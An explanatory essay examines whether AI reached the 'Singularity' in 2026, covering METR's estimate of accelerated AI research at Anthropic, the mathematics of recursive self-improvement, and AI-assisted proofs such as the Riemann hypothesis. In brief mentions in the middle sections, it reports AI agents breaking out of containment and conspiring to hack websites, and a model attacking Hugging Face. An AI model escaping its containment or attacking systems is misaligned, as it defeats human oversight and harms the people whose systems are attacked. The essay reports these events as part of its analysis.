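But a speaker's failure to define a word doesn't make the claim false, and other people have defined this one. Marcus quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which is so well known that the blogger jefftk (2026), who read Good's whole paper for *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had never seen anyone cite any other paragraph of it. Marcus also rejects each of the main meanings in turn, which shows that the claim is clear enough to test once someone chooses a meaning.

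Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the best answer to Marcus on 17 October 2026, when he told economists and bankers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok, "The singularity is here" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He described it as AI drastically increasing the overall pace of science and technology until people find it hard to keep up, and he quoted Vinge's definition. So at least one person in the industry now uses the word and defines it, though Anthropic's chief executive avoids it.

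Clark's evidence was that AI had begun to work at the frontier of science. Mathematicians had used it to propose solutions to long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars each. Biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch, and it could increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely. Clark thought no single example was as important as the fact that the same underlying technology was behind them all.

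These examples are good evidence that AI can do important research, but weaker evidence that science as a whole has sped up. Clark said that for half a century most countries had been adding researchers while getting fewer results from each one. If the Singularity is a faster pace of science, as he defined it, the test is whether that decline has reversed. He showed why a speed-up was likely, but he expected most of it in "the coming years" and had not yet shown that it was under way.

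### "There is no single ladder"

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two professors at the University of Sydney, argued in the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (31 July 2026) that the idea of AI surpassing people makes no sense. They write that human intelligence is inseparable from having a body and needs, which an AI model lacks. Because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, they say the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". They think people believe otherwise because of what they call anthropomorphic seduction, the tendency to imagine a mind behind anything that talks as we do.

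They are probably right that there is no single scale, but AI could surpass people without one. A person can be taller and heavier than someone else even if "size" has no exact meaning, and an AI that beat the best people at every intellectual task would likewise have surpassed them. Their argument that AI can't be compared with people is also in some tension with their conclusion, earlier in the same article, that AI falls short.

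Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, so a system that is very bad at children's tasks could still design its successor.

The argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a date. If AI overtakes people at chess in one decade and at law in another, there may be no moment when it overtakes them in general. Marcus, who also thinks that intelligence has many dimensions, doubts that future generations will look back on "a single magic moment". One year could still stand out if AI overtook people at unusually many things that year. Musk seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, that AI was "already superhuman at many things". But that would not be enough for anyone who defines the Singularity as AI surpassing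 people at all intellectual work.

### Curves that always look steep

Seth told Live Science that every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point. Altman had made the same observation a year earlier, writing that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". Seth takes this as a reason to distrust the feeling that something special is happening, while Altman takes it as a reason to expect a gentle transition.

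Both could be right, but the point is a bigger problem for Altman. If the curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere, its shape can't distinguish "near" from "past" or "in" from "on the eve", so he needs other evidence to say where on it we are.

One way around Seth's objection is to measure whether doublings are getting closer together. Another is to check whether events have matched signs that people named before they could know how steep the present would look. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried this in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* on 15 September 2026. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to take an AI takeover seriously once AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI solved major mathematical problems, even those with Clay prizes (Aaronson, 2026). He thinks that these things have now happened,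 and he has little patience for people who once said these signs would convince them and now ask for different ones.

This is better evidence than a feeling of steepness, but Aaronson wrote the list from memory after the events, when it is easier to remember the signs that came true than those that didn't. The signs were also meant as warnings that something might follow. A list written in 2006, with the failed signs left in, would be more convincing.

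### Tools that make tools

Crowcroft told Live Science that using tools to build better tools is nothing new, and that people have done it since "the flint and iron age". In computing, he said, the practice goes back to compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a machine can run.

Compilers are a good example because they can work on themselves. A programmer who has written a better compiler can use it to compile its own code, which makes it run faster. Doing this again gains nothing, since the faster compiler produces the same output as before. The improvement stops after one round because the ideas for a better compiler have to come from a person.

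Good's machine would supply them itself. The important difference is how much of the work still depends on people. If people do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast tools cannot make the whole job more than ten times as fast. If they do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. No flint tool or compiler has come close to removing people from the work entirely, but if that happened, the limit would disappear and each improvement could help to produce the next.

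Crowcroft accepts part of this. He said that the point at which AI's improvements come mainly from AI was "certainly a thing slowly arriving", and gave the example of coding agents being used to rewrite the networking software in OpenAI's data centres. His view is closer to those of Hassabis and Altman than his tone suggests, since "soft" and "larval" both imply that the full process has not started.

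Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology", also makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless something like it causes a break, and that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company while the wider economy carried on much as before.

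### Speculation and publicity

Huang was the most prominent of those who dismissed the whole discussion. In an interview published on 23 July, he said that "science fiction" should not influence policy and called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" (Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that by August he was calling talk of the Singularity and of conscious AI "made up". On 10 September he told investors that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). Crowcroft, in Live Science, accused Musk and people at OpenAI and Anthropic of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat".

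Hassabis partly confirmed the suspicion when he admitted to being provocative, though he said he was trying to alarm governments, not attract customers. But Huang has his own interests, since he sells the chips that AI companies use, and he has told Axios that overreaction could slow AI adoption. Much of what he dismisses is also a separate claim about AI ending humanity. Showing that claim to be nonsense would not refute the claim that AI could accelerate its own development, because AI could do so without ending humanity.

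Some AI executives have made statements and decisions that could work against their own interests. Altman described a cap on self-improvement as a conclusion he regretted reaching. Amodei wants a law that would require independent testing of frontier models and let the government block releases, including Anthropic's. In August Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to concentrate on the future of AGI, according to Axios. Executives who only wanted publicity would be more likely to praise their models and oppose regulation, although a cynic could answer that large companies can afford regulation better than small ones and that calling for limits is a way to boast about a product's power. These statements and decisions suggest that the executives believe much of what they say, but don't show that they are right.

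### Bostrom's middle position

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence since the 1990s, took neither side. The Week reported in August that he had told Business Insider the beginning of the Singularity could be like crossing the event horizon of a black hole, when the person falling in notices nothing different.

If so, the ordinariness of daily life in 2026 is evidence neither for nor against Musk's claim. A physicist can calculate where a black hole's horizon is from its mass, and so can tell travellers they have crossed it even though they felt nothing. Nobody has a formula like that for AI, so Musk and Altman have no obvious way of knowing that we have crossed a comparable horizon.

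Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought AI still lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from its work. He compared using it to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". METR's time horizons don't capture this weakness, because they compare AI with people who are also new to each task.

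Riemer and Peter treat the same limitation as decisive. They point out that a model's internal settings are fixed once a company has trained it, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. Making a better one takes another training run, which people start. But in Good's account, the machine designs a different, better machine and doesn't have to change itself. A frozen model could do that if it was capable enough at AI research. If people continued to do an essential part of the work between one model and the next, that would count against an intelligence explosion.

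Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez in July that in a real Singularity, AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. That seems to be an extra requirement. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it, so he didn't think that an intelligence explosion required a machine with independent goals.

### After the mathematics

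Seth, Crowcroft, Riemer, Peter, Jackson and Bostrom made these remarks in July or August, before the main mathematical results of the autumn, so they could not have considered them. The results might not have changed their minds much. Seth had already told Live Science that AI was very good at mathematical proofs, and his complaint was about common sense and the physical world. Riemer and Peter had already accepted that AI far exceeds people at some things.

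Marcus has not changed his conclusion in response to the new results. On 7 October, after OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics by an unreleased model, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or it could have no generality at all and be a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He complained that OpenAI had revealed too little about its method for anyone to tell which.

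*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" on 22 November, the day Musk announced superintelligence. But Marcus argued that AGI would not have needed Alpöge, a mathematician who had guided Anthropic's model over several months.

Aaronson's charge that Marcus moved the goalposts doesn't really apply. Marcus had said in the summer that the Singularity required AI as good as experts at everything and then some, and he applied much the same standard in November. An AI that can do any intellectual task a person can should also be able to direct a research project. Marcus's prediction that no Singularity will come this decade is more open to doubt, because it depends on how long AI will still need people to direct its research.

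VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), published five days later, draws a different conclusion from much the same facts. It grants that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results, but concludes that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It had not been crossed by Good's definition, because Alpöge was still needed. Clark's definition depends on the speed of science, which could increase greatly with a mathematician still in charge.

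## Is AI speeding up its own development?

In Good's version of the Singularity, AI first makes AI improve faster, and that speed-up then causes further speed-ups. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 looking for the first step and probably found it, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work. Nobody has shown the second step, although there is a fairly simple formula for when it should happen.

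### What AI does in the laboratory

To improve a model, researchers start with an idea, such as a different way of choosing training examples. They write code to test it, run an experiment on a small model, and use the results to decide whether to include the idea in the next large training run, which can use thousands of chips for weeks. AI did some of this work in 2026, but full recursive self-improvement would require it to do all of it.

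AI wrote most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. AI also made experiments faster to set up. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. AI agents at Google DeepMind also control part of the computing power used to develop future Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

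People still choose the goals, judge which results matter and decide what to try next. Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, argues that generating code has become comparatively easy for AI, while software architecture, planning and understanding very large programs remain hard. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found similar limits at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

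Eight times as much code would produce less than eight times as much research. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much less. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and research output depends equally on code and on everything else. A standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas raises each input to a power that reflects its importance, then multiplies the results. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research. The other models METR tried also gave more than 2 times.

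That calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. One reason to doubt this is that the firms Chen and Stratton studied produced 30% more lines without a clear rise in finished projects. On the other hand, METR assumed that AI helped only with code, which would make the result too low.

Staff surveys are even harder to interpret. In October, Anthropic staff voting by emoji in informal Slack polls put their average speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had noticed that the company counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more important criticism in that review was that Anthropic, in arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research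 was very low, had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

### When does the loop run away?

The condition is easiest to see if AI did all the research, so that people no longer set the pace. Software efficiency is how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy ideas have already been found by then, so the next doubling takes more work.

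Which effect wins depends on a number called r, the number of doublings in software efficiency that result from each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort means all the research anyone has done so far. The argument takes three steps:

1. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
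2. After each doubling there are twice as many AI researchers, so they do any given amount of research in half the time.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last, which is the same as 2^((1−r)/r).

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, even with machines doing all the work. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

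| r | Each doubling takes | Sixth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 14.3 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.4 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.1 months | 1.7 years |

The AI researchers achieve ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, in three years if r is 1.2 and in twelve years if r is 0.8. Full automation is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, though a thousandfold gain in twelve years would still bring major change.

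Measuring r for language models is hard because their makers have been adding chips and researchers while finding better methods. It is therefore uncertain whether r is above or below 1.

The value of r could also start above 1 and fall as researchers use up the good ideas. The doublings would then speed up for a while before slowing down. This is Chalmers's worry about shrinking gains, applied to software.

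### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas as well as think of them, which the formula above leaves out. A thousand researchers sharing a fixed set of chips may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) compares this to Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

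This objection can turn the explosion into a slowdown. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Doubling the labour then makes research only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). If we use this figure in the third step above and keep the chips for experiments fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/1.41 times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, the ratio is 1.26 instead of 0.89. Each doubling now takes less time than the last only if r is above 2.

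One reply is that better software also reduces the number of chips many experiments need. A model that once needed a hundred chips to train might need fifty, so an efficiency gain increases the number of experiments researchers can run as well as the effective workforce. Another reply is that an estimate of r from past research may already account for the shortage of chips, in which case subtracting it again would count it twice. The first reply seems stronger, although it applies less well to experiments that are informative only at full size.

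METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so readers cannot check this finding. A year is also a short time for diminishing returns to appear.

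### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI, which METR used mostly to analyse the data, but no other payment.

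Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have been surprising. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and answers that someone can grade.

The public evidence is mainly an index. The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since, then compared their slopes. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees could start using them. According to Mowshowitz, someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change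 of pace, but that argument no longer works when the internal models are included.

If progress on the index is twice as fast, a gain that used to take a year takes six months. The table converts METR's estimates this way.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Time for a gain that used to take a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | 6 months, plausibly 4 to 9 |
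| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) | 6.3 months (4.3 to 8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 4.1 to 10.9 months |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 8.6 months |

The third row is more worrying than the second. The 95% range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave very little to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

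The last row is also hard to interpret. METR offers two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic progressed slowly before late 2025, that would also make its later progress look faster. Anthropic's best models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, so those tests can no longer measure much further improvement.

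METR had other evidence for its conclusion, but Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore has a moderately strong statistical case and METR's assurance that the unredacted case is stronger. METR has some credibility here because it had published a trial in which AI slowed programmers down and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

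Anthropic's own account was slightly more cautious. In August it said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated from the figures there that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires it to recognise "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" once progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic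 acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

Some of the speed-up may have had causes other than AI. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one researcher said it was probably the biggest factor.

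METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

When Musk wrote to Holz in January, Anthropic's models were perhaps already improving faster than before, but AI may not have been the main reason, as it probably was by October. If METR is right, AI became the main cause of the acceleration sometime in 2026, which is a better argument for calling 2026 the year of the Singularity than any Musk gave at the time.

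Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra works through why:

1. Progress comes from more chips and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and the growth in chips stays the same, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double. If methods used to contribute twice as much as chips, they have to arrive two and a half times as fast.
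2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and there are no extra chips for experiments, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses two to three times, which gives four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the multiple has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, it might be about ten.

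Cotra notes that this is close to the figure of 12 times in Anthropic's polls, and asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Both numbers are very rough, so their agreement only weakly supports either.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This estimate probably comes from splitting the doubling into two factors that multiply to 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in that sense, its factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and other causes supply 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Taking 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1.8, so the method makes little difference here.

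The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters much more. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times the old pace, and about 2.4 if it is 3 times the old pace. The 80% figure is also a guess.

In forecasts made less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Ryan Greenblatt, who also follows AI progress closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Either the forecasters' models were wrong or the 1.7 result is too high. The group mostly concluded that its model was wrong and brought its forecasts forward, even though most of METR's best evidence is secret.

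### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research that same autumn. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives the report's figures on code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, but Google saw no significant acceleration. About 88% of code changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

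The 88% figure measures how often people are involved, not how fast the work goes, so it doesn't contradict METR's findings. An engineer could guide every change and still finish twice as many as before. People were also involved in the work at Anthropic.

The real disagreement is about overall pace, but the two companies may not have measured the same thing. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with the 19 months before, using models that the company had not released. Google assessed itself, and might not have counted a speed-up by a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, as "significant". Both companies may also be right, if Anthropic got more out of its models than Google did. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits that explanation fairly well.

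In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, gave a different account, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International connects this with Google's faster releases, which included four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But these launches are weak evidence about the pace of research, because a company can release several versions of much the same work.

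The facts are unlikely to have changed so much in six weeks. Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely, for AI that helps people design, train and debug new models, which the October report had already described. Both accounts could also be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and AI's help may have kept it at its old rate. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though progress had not accelerated. The two statements also had different purposes. Safety reports call for caution about claiming that AI is building itself. Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview, and he had reason to sound impressive because his parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in a year.

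### A one-off gain or a runaway loop?

Anthropic's pace could have doubled once and then stayed at the new level. New methods have caused such jumps before. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a discovery can raise the pace for a while even if AI did not help make it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that the jump at Mythos might instead have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR's later work makes this an unlikely explanation for the whole year.

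Telling a single jump from a runaway loop requires seeing how long the next few gains take. Suppose a gain that used to take a year now takes six months. After a single jump, the next gain also takes six months. In a fully automated loop with r at 1.2 and no shortage of chips, the next gain takes 5.3 months and the one after that takes 4.8. Nobody could detect the difference at first, because METR's range for the current figure runs from four to nine months. Five such gains would take 30 months after a single jump and 24 months in the loop.

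The cause of the gains matters as much as their timing. The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would be gains that kept accelerating while the number of chips and researchers stayed the same and AI took over more of the work people now do, such as choosing which experiments to run. Companies are unlikely to hold chips and staff constant for a test, so evaluators would have to estimate the effects of changes in both, as METR did.

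A steady pace would not entirely rule out a feedback loop. Cotra reasons that AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate, because the easy ideas run out sooner. A constant doubled pace could therefore mean AI is improving its own research ability just fast enough to offset the harder problems, which is roughly what happens when r is 1. METR's comparison of one year with the period before it cannot distinguish these cases. Doing so would take several more measurements at Anthropic and similar ones at other companies.

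## Did AI surpass human intellect in 2026?

By the time Musk announced "unequivocal" superintelligence on 22 November, AI was probably better than people at proving theorems. Two days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. But this reading of the Singularity requires AI to surpass people at *all* intellectual work, and in December 2026 the best people still outperformed it at several tasks, including some that needed no expertise.

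### Six months of mathematics

The run of results began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly famous open problem. It was the first to do so, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. These are some of the best-known results since then:

| Date in 2026 | Result | Source of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, is false | OpenAI's model |
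| 19 July | The Jacobian conjecture, about when certain algebraic formulas can be run backwards, is false | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| September | The Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids can break down | OpenAI's model |
| 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 open problems | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge with Claude |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |

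Alpöge's model worked on the Jacobian conjecture during the football World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking on the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations.

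The October release is the best evidence of what AI can do without an expert guiding it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made headway on about 9% of the problems, all of which were open. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code that a computer could check.

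In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a year was four. Counterexamples, which tireless searching helps to find, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The problems that remain open don't show that humans are superior, because people haven't solved them either.

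No counterexample could have settled VP ≠ VNP, a theorem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. Both take one number from each row and column, multiply them together, and add up the products from every possible choice. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, which allows so much cancellation that a computer needs only about n³ steps for a table with n rows. The permanent has no minus signs. For 20 rows it has about 2.4 × 10^18 products, and even the best known methods take roughly twice as long for each extra row.

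The theorem rules out computing the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a fixed power of n. Aaronson reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, both with Lean versions. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

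Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by one and themselves. They become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how wrong that estimate can be.

It does this through the zeta function, which starts as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

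When s is 2, the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p gives the same total. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a guide that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request, explains that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out the factors produces each whole number once. The function therefore contains information about the primes, although the sum is not written in terms of them.

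Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a "real" and an "imaginary" part, like the two coordinates of a point on a plane. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for reasons mathematicians understand well. The hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line.

Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime estimate, and a zero with real part σ makes a wave that grows roughly like x^σ. The zeros mirror each other across the line, so any zero to the left of it would have a partner to the right that makes a bigger wave. If they are all on the line, the error never gets much bigger than the square root of x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error there must be below about 1.1 million, and a similar limit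 holds for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive of about 17 million lines with the proof, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, so nobody has to read the 17 million lines to know that the conclusion is right.

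But a proof could pass the kernel and still be worthless, for example if its author had quietly redefined the zeta function. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks, which people completed within a day:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean. Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
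2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a lookalike. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched.
4. The proof has to be valid even if Lean's kernel has a bug. Several other checkers, by different programmers in different languages, accepted it too.

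Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his checks at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, the company whose result he was checking. However, the verdicts came from the checkers, and anyone can download the files and repeat the checks.

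The proof's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. Alpöge's note put a written version at more than 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the final argument is only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that Lean's library lacked.

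Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein checked it at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and six kernels accepted it. Five days before the release, Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify the argument massively.

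### What did Alpöge contribute, and what did Claude?

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. The method shows that there are few points of some kind by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so there are at most d such points, or d/10 if each is a zero ten times over. These repeated zeros, or "multiplicity", make the method powerful, but detecting them requires differentiation, and it is far from obvious how to differentiate a whole number.

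In the OpenAI release of 6 October, Alpöge recognised one argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. There they imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over primes up to X, and Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

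Alpöge writes that from then on Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits he has little mastery of one of the main areas involved, and says that Claude, not he, is the expert on some parts. He seems to have supplied the direction and taste, and Claude most of the technical work and at least one of the central ideas. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, under six weeks, though the two had been working together for months.

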